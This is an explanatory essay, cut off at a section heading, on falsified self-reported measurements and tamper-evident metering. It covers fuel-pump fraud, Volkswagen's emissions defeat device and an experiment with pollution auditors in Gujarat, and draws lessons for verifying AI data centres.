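# Falsified Self-Reported Measurements and Tamper-Evident Metering, from Car Emissions to AI Data Centres

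## How a reported measurement can be false

A self-reported measurement is a figure that a regulated party produces about its own conduct and gives to the body that enforces the rule. Factories report their chimney emissions, shops report their sales, and governments report their stocks of nuclear material. *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes an early example. James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents using a sealed counter of the engine's revolutions, which his inspectors read from time to time to calculate the royalty. Watt could not watch every engine, so he had to rely on an instrument on the customer's premises, and the customer would owe him less if it undercounted. In modern terms, the customer was the operator, the party that runs the thing being measured, and Watt was the verifier, the party that must decide whether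 to believe the figures.

Governments now face Watt's problem with data centres. Reporting duties that begin above a set amount of computation, export rules for AI chips and proposed limits on AI systems all depend on records that the data centre's operator keeps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that several jurisdictions already require AI developers to report on themselves, and says that such reports cannot replace outside verification.

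### The measurement chain

The measurement chain is the series of steps between a physical quantity and the figure a verifier accepts. In a fuel pump, for example, fuel flows through a meter, and a sensor turns the flow into electrical pulses. A circuit board converts the pulses into gallons using a calibration factor, the number of pulses per gallon, and calculates the price. The pump stores running totals and, in many models, a log of changes to its settings. The display and receipt show the result to the customer. Every year or two, an inspector audits the pump by running fuel into a certified measuring can and comparing the amount in the can with the amount on the display.

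Someone can falsify the figure at any of these steps, and a sound check at one step may miss falsification at another. In 1998 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four people over what they believed was the first computer-aided petrol fraud in the United States. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up*, altered circuit boards made the pumps deliver less fuel than they displayed, except when a customer bought exactly one, five or ten gallons, the amounts that county inspectors routinely tested. The Los Angeles Times' *Area Gas Pump Survey Shows No Tampering* puts the scheme at 140 pump meters in 12 stations. It brought in about $1 million over roughly a year and cost each customer about a dollar on average. After drivers complained, undercover inspectors pumped other amounts and found the shortfall. Zev Yaroslavsky's *A measure of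 good news* (2012), an article from a county supervisor's website, records that a station owner and his brother pleaded guilty to felony conspiracy in 1999.

The Los Angeles boards both altered the processing and behaved differently during the test. A defeat device is a design feature that makes a product behave differently under test than in normal use, and Volkswagen's diesel software is the best-known example.

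A measurement can be falsified at the sensor, before any processing takes place. If a householder wires a bypass around an electricity meter, the meter still correctly counts the current that reaches it, but misses the rest. Processing can also go wrong through a setting that nobody thought to protect. *Monitoring and Metering* recounts how sales staff found that they could set the tariff on one make of prepayment electricity meter so low that a small credit lasted almost for ever. The stored record can also be edited, as when a used-car seller winds back the odometer.

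An operator can also submit a false report when the instrument and the record are both right. After the deregulation of Britain's railways, train companies in the London area booked ticket sales at whichever stations gave them a larger share of the takings. The auditor at the end of the chain may also be compliant. Autobody News' *Pennsylvania Inspection Station Owner Charged for Issuing Fake Stickers* reports that police charged the owner of a vehicle inspection station with allegedly issuing safety and emissions stickers for cars that never came to the premises and so were never measured.

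A verifier can catch some of these tricks with an independent second measurement, a reading of the same activity from an instrument that the operator does not control. Electricity companies do this with a feeder meter, which records the supply to perhaps 30 houses at once. If the feeder meter shows much more current than those houses have paid for, someone is probably stealing. The comparison is rough, because customers hoard prepaid credit and meter readers lie about when they took their readings. Anderson considers it useful for little more than giving investigators leads and checking the books statistically.

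### Error, loopholes and fraud

A reported measurement can be wrong without being dishonest. Fuel pumps wear and drift, so the rules allow a margin of error. Los Angeles County allows 6 cubic inches on a five-gallon test, or about 0.5%. British pumps may err between −0.5% and +1.0%, according to Hampshire County Council's *At the filling station*.

Large errors can be innocent too. Virginia's inspectors found a diesel pump that was 64 cubic inches, or 5.5%, short on five gallons. The shortfall cost the customer about a dollar, according to WTVR (2026), a Richmond television station. The state took the pump out of service, and the company repaired it the same day. Another Virginia gas station was giving customers an extra 14 cubic inches on every five gallons.

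The direction of measurement errors is a better guide to intent than their size, because honest faults fall on both sides of the true value. When the Los Angeles Times tested a gallon at each of 15 stations in Ventura County, eight were exact, four were slightly short and three were slightly over. *Handbook 44* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) model code for weighing and measuring equipment, treats a business as failing to maintain its equipment properly if the errors found there are predominantly in its own favour. An inspector need not prove that anyone intended them. The code also requires whoever adjusts a device to bring its error as close to zero as practicable. Without these two rules, a station could set every pump half a per cent short and still pass every inspection.

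Such a station would have been exploiting a loosely written test rather than falsifying a measurement. The long-running American dispute over "hot fuel" is a current example of the same thing. Petrol expands by about 1% for every 15-degree (Fahrenheit) rise in temperature, but pumps dispense the same volume whatever the temperature, as a Los Angeles County official explained in a news article reproduced by Oil Watchdog (2008), a campaign group. A warm gallon therefore contains less fuel than a cool one, even though the meter is accurate and the receipt is true. The effect of a 15-degree difference is twice the largest error the county's inspectors would tolerate.

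It is also unclear how much drivers lose. Staff at the California Energy Commission valued the extra fuel that motorists would get from temperature-correcting pumps at $438 million a year. According to a critique published by NIST, stations would simply charge a different price for the different unit. Whoever is right, only a change in the rule could address any loss, because better seals and more inspections would not affect it.

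Whether a practice is a loophole or a fraud depends on how the rule is worded, and legislators now add a general clause to cover what the specific tests miss. The American handbook requires that equipment not facilitate fraud. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers measuring instruments, bans any feature likely to facilitate it. Under such a clause, a pump that is accurate only at the volumes inspectors usually test is illegal, even if it passes every prescribed test.

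The other remedy is to keep the operator from knowing the test. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that an AI developer who knows the detailed content of a test can produce something that passes it while defeating its purpose, so the verifier may need secrets of its own.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant

The two kinds of protection against interference are tamper resistance and tamper evidence. A tamper-resistant device is hard to interfere with. For example, the makers of prepayment electricity meters encrypt each credit token with a key unique to one meter, so that the token is difficult to forge and works only on that meter. A tamper-evident device may be easy to interfere with, but interference leaves a trace that a later check can find.

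The classic example of a tamper-evident device is the lead-and-wire seal on a pump. The wire runs through holes drilled in the screws of the adjustment mechanism. Anyone with pliers can cut it, but nobody can reach the adjuster without doing so. European guidance treats seals and physical protection as complements. WELMEC (2008), the association of Europe's legal metrology authorities, cites the international rule that seals belong on the parts of a pump that designers cannot physically protect in any other way.

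American regulators accepted an electronic counterpart to seals in 1989. Simple pumps have two counters that advance whenever someone changes the calibration or configuration. Pumps that allow unrestricted remote adjustment must keep a full log of the date, time, setting and new value. In an invented example from NIST training slides (2019), the log shows that someone changed a pump's calibration to 994 pulses per gallon late on the Thursday before the Fourth of July weekend, and to 1,041 before dawn on the following Monday. Similar pairs of changes appear around ordinary weekends and at Thanksgiving and Christmas.

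With the lower factor, the pump displays a gallon after dispensing about 4.5% less fuel. If 1,041 is the true figure, customers get less fuel than they pay for on busy weekends, and the pump is accurate whenever an inspector is likely to visit. A five-gallon test on a Tuesday would find nothing wrong. The inspector could learn from a broken wire seal that somebody had opened the adjuster, but not when or how often, or in which direction they had adjusted it.

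Tamper evidence works only if someone competent looks for it. In an experiment that Anderson describes in another chapter, *Security Printing and Seals*, Sonia Trujillo used low-tech means to tamper with nine of thirty food and drug products and asked 71 specialists in tamper detection to identify the altered ones. They did no better than chance. Seals also break for innocent reasons, so a broken one may not be enough for a prosecution, and the people who apply them can be careless or corrupt. Even so, Anderson considers making tampering evident a more realistic aim than making it impossible, at least for things like identity cards that remain in other people's possession.

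### Who pays the auditor

In Los Angeles, county inspectors test pumps, but in Texas a licensed firm under contract with the pump's operator must test each pump at least every two years, under section 2310.102 of the Texas Occupations Code (2019). The firm sends its findings to the state within ten business days, according to *Device Performance Review*, a page from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation.

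The Texas firm is a third-party auditor, an outside company that checks an operator's figures, and it has a conflict of interest. The station owner, not the drivers who rely on its verdict, chooses it, pays it and can hire a competitor next time. A firm known for strictness risks losing customers to a more lenient one. A firm can be lenient without taking a bribe, by rounding a borderline reading in the owner's favour or by not repeating a doubtful test. An auditor is captured when it has come to serve the audited party at the expense of those who rely on the audit.

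The strength of this incentive varies. A firm that also repairs pumps may gain by finding faults, and firms want to keep their licences. Auditors can also be penalised. In Britain, companies that ran electronic curfew tags billed the Ministry of Justice for monitoring people who were dead or in prison, and *Security Printing and Seals* records multimillion-pound fines for both the companies and their auditors. But such fines come years later, if at all, while the client pays the auditor every year.

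### When cheating pays

The economics can be put in one line. Let *G* be what the operator gains by cheating, *p* the probability of detection and *F* the penalty on detection. For an operator who cares only about money and keeps the gain either way, cheating pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose a cheat gains $1 million, as in the Los Angeles fraud, and the law sets a fine of $5 million, five times the profit. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected penalty is 0.1 × $5 million = $500,000, so the cheat still gains $500,000 on average. To bring the average gain to zero, the verifier must double either the fine, to $10 million, or the chance of detection, to one in five, and must raise one of them somewhat further for cheating to lose money on average.

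Real penalties are often far smaller. The company in the Los Angeles case and its president settled the civil suit for $640,000 without admitting liability, and part of that sum covered the investigation and training for future inspections. The payment was less than the estimated gain, so the scheme would have been profitable even if detection had been certain. The estimated gain was about $7,000 for each of the 140 altered meters. TDLR's *Motor Fuel Metering and Quality Penalties and Sanctions* sets a fine of $3,500 to $5,000 in Texas today for knowingly using a device that falsifies the measure of fuel. Applied once to each meter, that fine would also have been less than the gain.

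Fines are only part of *F*. The Texas schedule also lets the state revoke a licence or registration, which could cost a station far more than $5,000, and the Los Angeles defendants faced felony charges. The prospect of prison or of losing a business may deter someone whom fines alone would not.

*p* is harder to judge because it depends as much on the kind of test as on the number of tests. An inspector could have visited the Los Angeles stations every week with a five-gallon can and found nothing, because the altered boards were accurate at five gallons. More such inspections would have left *p* close to zero, while a single purchase of an odd amount raised it sharply. The operator also does not know the true value of *p* when deciding whether to cheat. According to The Christian Science Monitor, swindlers often regard short measure as the perfect crime because they expect the public either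 not to notice small overcharges or to do nothing about them. A check will deter very few operators if they do not believe in it, even though it will catch some of them.

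## Volkswagen's diesel software

The altered petrol pumps in Los Angeles were accurate only at the volumes that inspectors used. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software designed to cheat the official emissions test. On the road, the models with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times.

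Nitrogen oxides (NOx) help form ozone and fine particles. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) announcement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* links them with asthma attacks and premature deaths.

### The trade-off in a diesel engine

A diesel engine injects fuel into hot compressed air, where it mixes unevenly and burns, producing both soot and NOx. Engineers can reduce either pollutant, but usually with some drawback. *How They Did It*, a study by Contag, Li and colleagues, computer scientists in Bochum and San Diego, gives the fullest public account of the options and of what Volkswagen did with them.

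Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine cuts NOx but makes more soot. A filter catches the soot but clogs, so about every 500 km the engine must run hot for 10 to 15 minutes to burn it off. A NOx trap stores the gas for 30 seconds to five minutes. The engine must then burn a fuel-rich mixture for a few seconds to clear the trap, which wastes fuel and produces more soot. Injecting urea into the exhaust works better than a trap, but the car must carry a tank of the fluid and somebody must refill it.

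For Volkswagen these were commercial problems. New York's attorney general alleged that the company's soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. In the cars with 3-litre engines, using enough urea would have required a bigger tank and left a smaller boot, according to the statement of facts that the Justice Department published with Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement. Volkswagen also admitted there that in 2006 its managers realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the stricter American limits and attract enough buyers, and chose to cheat the test instead.

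### How the software recognised a test

In the American test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds for 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 11.04 miles. The pattern is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly what speeds a car's own sensors will register during a test.

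The engine's control unit contained a function called "acoustic condition" that checked whether the car was being tested. If temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits when the engine started, the software treated the drive as a test. It then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. Each official driving pattern has a known curve of distance against time, and the software stored upper and lower bounds around several of these curves. The engine ran in its clean mode until the car's distance fell outside every pair of bounds, and then the software switched it to road mode. For example, a car that covered ten miles on a motorway in its first ten minutes would be far ahead of the city test, which covers eleven miles in half an hour.

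Road mode could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust the engine recirculated. In the 3-litre cars, a related device reduced the urea dose.

The software treated every trip as a test until it had evidence otherwise, because switching to road mode in a laboratory could have exposed the scheme. Staying in test mode on an ordinary trip only used a little more fuel and wore the car's parts a little faster. General Motors had used a much simpler way to detect tests in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off, so a car with it on was not being tested. Whenever it was on, the engine burned a richer mixture, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the legal limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

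In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in the clean mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. When they explained this to two supervisors, each told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then reversed the logic, so that cars started in road mode and changed to clean mode when the software recognised a test. They also added a check for steering wheel movement, because drivers don't turn the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road during routine maintenance, and its employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

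### What the firmware showed

Contag and colleagues collected engine software (firmware) from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. They wrote a program that searches the code for pairs of curves that set upper and lower limits on distance over time, and compares them with the official driving patterns. The program successfully analysed 924 of 963 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in 406 of these, or 44%. At least one curve was active in 333 of the 406 images. In the other 73, the manufacturer had set the values so that no trip could match. The team also confirmed that the function changed the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images.

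The team took whatever firmware it could get and often had several versions for one model, so the 44% does not estimate the share of Volkswagens that cheated. The images span eight years and more than a dozen models. Documents from 2005 and 2006 describe the acoustic condition without driving curves. It had five curves by 2007, seven by early 2009, and later ten. Some Passat firmware from December 2014 matched more official tests than any other firmware and included the steering-wheel check, although California was already investigating the company. Images dated as late as October 2016, a year after Volkswagen's public admission, still contained matching curves, though other settings may have affected whether the curves did anything.

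Bosch, a German parts supplier, made the control unit and its software, and each carmaker filled in numerical settings for its own models. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created this function and Volkswagen had switched it on. An inspector who read only the program could therefore have found the function, but would have needed a car's settings to tell whether it was active.

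The same Bosch unit controlled the diesel Fiat 500X, in which the researchers found a cruder device that used a timer instead of driving curves. The software cleared the NOx trap less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the engine started. Europe's laboratory test at the time lasted about 20 minutes. Bosch's documentation labelled the two sets of instructions "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler said its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared.

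The search program scanned an average firmware image in less than two minutes, far less time than a laboratory test takes. However, it would have missed the Fiat timer, which the researchers found by hand. Firmware scanning can quickly find more copies of a known defeat device but offers much less protection against a new kind.

### Why certification missed it

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must obtain a certificate from the EPA, which relies mostly on evidence from the manufacturer. The manufacturer submits its own results from the published tests and must describe and justify every feature that changes the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or any other reading. Volkswagen left the cheating software out of its applications and declared that its cars complied.

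Repeating the laboratory test would have confirmed Volkswagen's figures, because they were accurate for the car in the laboratory. More tests of the same kind would not have made detection more likely, just as more checks with a five-gallon can would not have exposed the fuel pumps in Los Angeles. The scheme therefore survived certification for every model year from 2009 to 2015.

People inside the company recognised much earlier that the software was a way to cheat emissions tests. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function, borrowed from Audi, was pure "cycle-beating" and that they could not use it in that form in the American project. When engineers objected to a supervisor that November, he decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

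### The road tests

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, knew that diesels in Europe emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to test diesels sold under the stricter American limits to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine-emissions centre at West Virginia University that ran the tests. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), from the same centre, put the project's award at about $69,000.

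In spring 2013 the team fitted three diesel cars with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers carried in the car to sample its exhaust. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, identified the cars only as Vehicles A, B and C. Vehicle A had a NOx trap, and B and C used urea. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two cars with high emissions were Volkswagens.

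The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the American limit of 0.043 in brackets.

| Route | Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles area | 0.614 (14×) | 0.344 (8×) | 0.048 (1.1×) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23×) | 0.809 (19×) | 0.070 (1.6×) |
| Mountain road, Mount Baldy | 1.505 (35×) | 0.671 (16×) | 0.409 (10×) |
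| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34×) | 0.675 (16×) | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 (19×) | 0.053 (1.2×) |

The researchers could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and A and B easily passed the official test in CARB's laboratory, at 0.022 and 0.016 grams. The portable instrument's NOx readings for Vehicle B were within about 10% of the laboratory's when both measured the same runs, so instrument error did not explain the high road readings. Starting the road tests with warm engines should have lowered the results, because the official test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher.

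Outside the mountains, Vehicle C's emissions stayed fairly close to the limit with the same basic technology as Vehicle B, so hard driving conditions could not fully explain B's excess emissions. On a trip of almost 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, Vehicle B's emissions averaged six times the limit, although they dropped below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

The report did not accuse anyone of cheating. It suggested that Vehicle B might have too small a catalyst, or might be using urea sparingly so that drivers had to refill it less often. It also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. An independent second measurement had shown that the certified figure did not match the car's emissions on the road, but it could not show why.

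### From discrepancy to admission

Regulators took well over a year to find out why the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran more tests. A group inside the company prepared the answers, and its supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. In October 2014, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. Volkswagen also offered fixes and, that December, a voluntary recall.

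In 2015 the regulators used their strongest leverage, threatening not to certify the 2016 models, which would have kept the cars off the American market. Volkswagen supervisors still approved a script that continued the concealment for a meeting with CARB on 19 August, but an employee disobeyed and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and on 18 September the EPA issued a public notice of violation covering roughly 482,000 cars with 2-litre engines.

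Audi, which belongs to Volkswagen, took longer to admit that its 3-litre engines had a defeat device. In January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the models the next day. On 2 November, the day of the EPA's second notice, Volkswagen publicly denied that the software altered emissions in a forbidden way. Audi admitted to the defeat device 17 days later. By then, employees at both companies had destroyed documents about the American emissions problem. Volkswagen had used software to pass its laboratory tests, but it got through the investigation largely by giving false answers, which exhaust instruments cannot detect.

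### Testing cars on the road

The most direct remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary driving. The European Commission already had a working group on an on-road test before the scandal, and its members supplied most of the European data for a study by the ICCT (2014). The study covered 15 recent diesel cars on 97 trips totalling 6,400 km. The cars emitted, on average, about seven times Europe's NOx limit of 0.08 grams per kilometre.

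The European Union required a road test with portable instruments for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 0.168 grams per kilometre. The EU later cut this to 1.43 times the limit, or about 0.114 grams. Even the looser figure is 70% below the earlier average. In road measurements since then, diesels approved under the new rules have generally been much cleaner than earlier ones.

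An on-road test removes the clues that Volkswagen's software relied on, because the driver steers and the car follows no fixed pattern of speeds. However, the published European rules limit the test to set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer can tune an engine to be clean inside those ranges and dirty outside them. Software could also, in principle, detect the test from the analyser attached to the exhaust.

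Remote sensing avoids that problem because it changes nothing on board. A roadside instrument shines a beam through the exhaust plume of each passing car while a camera records the number plate. Each reading captures only a moment, when the driver may be braking or accelerating hard, so a single reading is weak evidence about a car. A regulator can average readings from many cars of each model to identify which models to test properly.

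Regulators have also begun to test more cars after they go on sale. Since September 2020, each EU country has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, the EPA told manufacturers a week after its first notice that it would screen for defeat devices and might test any vehicle under any conditions expected in normal driving. It did not disclose the exact conditions, which manufacturers had known in advance under the old test, making that test easy to beat.

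None of this reduced emissions from the cars already sold. CARB rejected an early recall plan for the 2-litre models. The two agencies approved repairs in stages between January 2017 and July 2018, but in September 2017 they rejected the proposed repair for Passats with manual gearboxes. A campaigner from Mums for Lungs said in 2026 that more than seven million diesels on British roads were still emitting too much.

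### What it cost

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, these came on top of earlier settlements worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The four sums total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each affected car sold in the United States. The settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars in use with the type of portable instrument that had exposed it. By July 2026 the company had paid more than €32 billion worldwide, according to *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*, an AFP report in Gulf News.

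Penalties on this scale would deter almost any company that expected to be caught. Volkswagen's managers evidently did not expect to be caught in 2006. By April 2014, when employees briefed a supervisor on the possible fines per car, the company had been selling the cars for years. Confessing would have brought most of the penalty at once, while concealment offered some chance of escaping it. A large fine can discourage a company from starting to cheat, but it can also give a company that is already cheating a reason to keep lying, unless the law rewards early confession.

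Individuals have faced consequences much more slowly. In May 2025, almost ten years after the admission, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced one to four and a half years in prison and another to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. Volkswagen's claim against Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, is still unsettled. He agreed in 2021 to pay the company €4.1 million towards damage of about €300 million, but a higher court in Celle declared the shareholders' approval of that deal invalid in October 2026 (Tageblatt, *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*, 2026; ntv, *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler*, 2026).

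### Defeat device or lawful calibration?

In July 2026, however, the High Court in London rejected most of the main allegations against five other carmakers. About 1.6 million motorists had brought claims against 14 manufacturers, and the trial examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Justice Sara Cockerill interpreted the emissions rules to mean that a defeat device must have an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the emission controls work differently when it senses the test, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The claimants could not succeed just by showing that the controls worked less well outside test conditions.

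The judge did find against some designs, including a coolant-temperature device in certain Mercedes cars, although that device did not make the emission controls less effective. A second trial on the consequences was due to begin in October, and Mercedes and the claimants' lawyers were considering appeals. The ruling also applies to about 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers.

Under American law, a feature is a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions, for instance if the feature protects the engine from damage or the official test substantially covers the same conditions. European rules use very similar words, but courts have read them differently. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Volkswagen software that reduced exhaust recirculation below 15 °C and above 33 °C was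 a defeat device. It also held that protecting the engine could not excuse a feature that would operate for most of the year. Much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for months at a time. The claimants' lawyers in London said that the High Court's ruling made Britain the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers could freely sell cars with such devices. But the judge found that most of the claims would have failed even under a different definition.

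Manufacturers reasonably argue that engine controls must respond to conditions. An engine needs different settings when it is cold, working hard uphill or at risk of damage, and some of those settings will produce more NOx. Volkswagen's driving curves are easy to judge because no engine control needs to detect whether a journey resembles an official test. Fiat's timer is harder to judge because it measured only how long the engine had been running. The labels in Bosch's documentation indicate the timer's purpose more clearly than its operation does. The Cadillac device fixed a stalling fault, so the American authorities' objection to its effect might not have been enough under the High Court's test.

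The definition also determines what evidence a regulator needs. A portable analyser can show that a car pollutes heavily on an ordinary road, which is strong evidence of a breach if the definition is based on effects. If it is based on purpose, the regulator also needs the software settings, design documents and internal emails. The manufacturer holds these, and Volkswagen employees deleted some of them before investigators could ask for them.

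## The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Volkswagen tested its own cars and gave the results to the regulator. Many regulators instead require an outside firm to take the measurements, but they usually let the operator choose and pay that firm, as Texas does for fuel pumps. The most direct evidence on whether this arrangement matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They changed the rules for auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants and kept the old rules at the rest.

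### How the old system worked

In 1995 farmers took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (3ie, 2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders. The state's pollution board could not police the factories alone. *Fighting Pollution with Data* (Pande and Datla, 2016), a Harvard teaching case, reports that it had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants. In 1996 the High Court therefore ordered plants of the types most likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor.

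A team of four visited each plant three times a year, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the rules limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred audit firms from acting as consultants to the plants they audited. The rules also let the board strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that filed no audit.

But the plant still hired the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, although proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile factory cost about 40,000. Some audits sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported. Rakesh Shah, an experienced auditor, told Pande and Datla that a firm bidding against 45 others had to lower its fees and then do less thorough work. He also said that a chief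 executive who did not want to clean up would force the auditor to write a harmless report.

By 2005 the plants were unhappy with the audits too. A group of dye makers sued to abolish them, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. The board thought most of the reports were too unreliable to use. In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to act on them.

### The four changes

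The experiment covered plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a treatment group, which came under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 plants, the control group, kept hiring their own auditors.

For plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an average audit with a small profit. Separate teams from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In these back-checks, they measured the same pollutants at the same outlets without warning, typically ten days after the auditor.

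The fourth change came in the second year, when the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Each visit had a 20% chance of a back-check, so an auditor's chance of being caught up in at least one grew with the number of visits they falsified. If the colleges selected each visit independently, there was an 89% chance that they would recheck at least one of ten falsified visits (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

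Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay, so the researchers could measure how much auditors falsified under the old rules.

### Readings just below the limit

The pattern was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported only 7% of control plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it (roughly 112 to 150 milligrams). The back-checks found only 19% in that range.

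Clustering just below a limit is a useful warning sign because a regulator can spot it in the reports without visiting a plant. However, accurate readings can also cluster there. A factory that spends as little as it can on filters will aim to emit just under the limit, and a regulator under industry's influence may have set the limit at the level most plants already emitted. In Gujarat the back-check readings ranged widely on both sides of the limit, so the cluster existed only in the auditors' reports.

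The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. Auditors who lied only about dirty plants would have reported those low readings, so many auditors probably measured nothing and wrote down a safe number, which was cheaper than sampling.

The table compares auditors' readings with back-checks at the end of the second year. The figures for all pollutants are approximate, calculated from the regression results of Duflo and colleagues.

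| Share of readings | Control plants: auditor | Control plants: back-check | Treatment plants: auditor | Treatment plants: back-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| All pollutants, at 75–100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Particulates, at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Auditors at control plants overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. Auditors at treatment plants overstated it by about 5 points, roughly 80% less. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, and auditors' particulate readings at treatment plants still clustered below the limit much more than the back-check readings did.

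Auditors may not have caused all of the gap at control plants. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen, so they could have run their equipment more cleanly on audit days, much as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. But treatment plants had the same advance notice, and their gap nearly closed. If they prepared for audits as much as control plants did, such preparation can explain only about 5 of the 29 points.

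The researchers chose control plants for back-checks partly to include auditors who were also working at treatment plants, so the 29 points are not an estimate for the whole state.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked at both treatment and control plants, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant. The difference across all firms was similar, at 15 points, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest firms. Compared with the back-checks, the same firms' readings understated pollution by about half as much at treatment plants as at control plants. This result is less certain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the rules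 had no effect.

The inequality for when cheating is worthwhile, *G* > *p* × *F*, helps to explain why the same firm would audit differently at different plants. At a control plant, an auditor who wrote a false report gained repeat business and saved the cost of sampling, with little chance of detection. Random assignment removed the repeat business, and back-checks made detection much more likely. The higher fee may also have increased the penalty, because an auditor who was struck off would lose better-paid work.

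The fee did not make honest work more profitable on average. The average payment rose by 21,000 rupees, but travel, sampling and analysis added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings.

Even under the old rules, some auditors were accurate. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper by the same four researchers, found that plants with high-quality auditors received fewer costly penalties from the board. The researchers suggest that these auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from scrutiny. If so, an auditor whose reputation the regulator trusts can sell that protection to clients.

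### Which part did the work?

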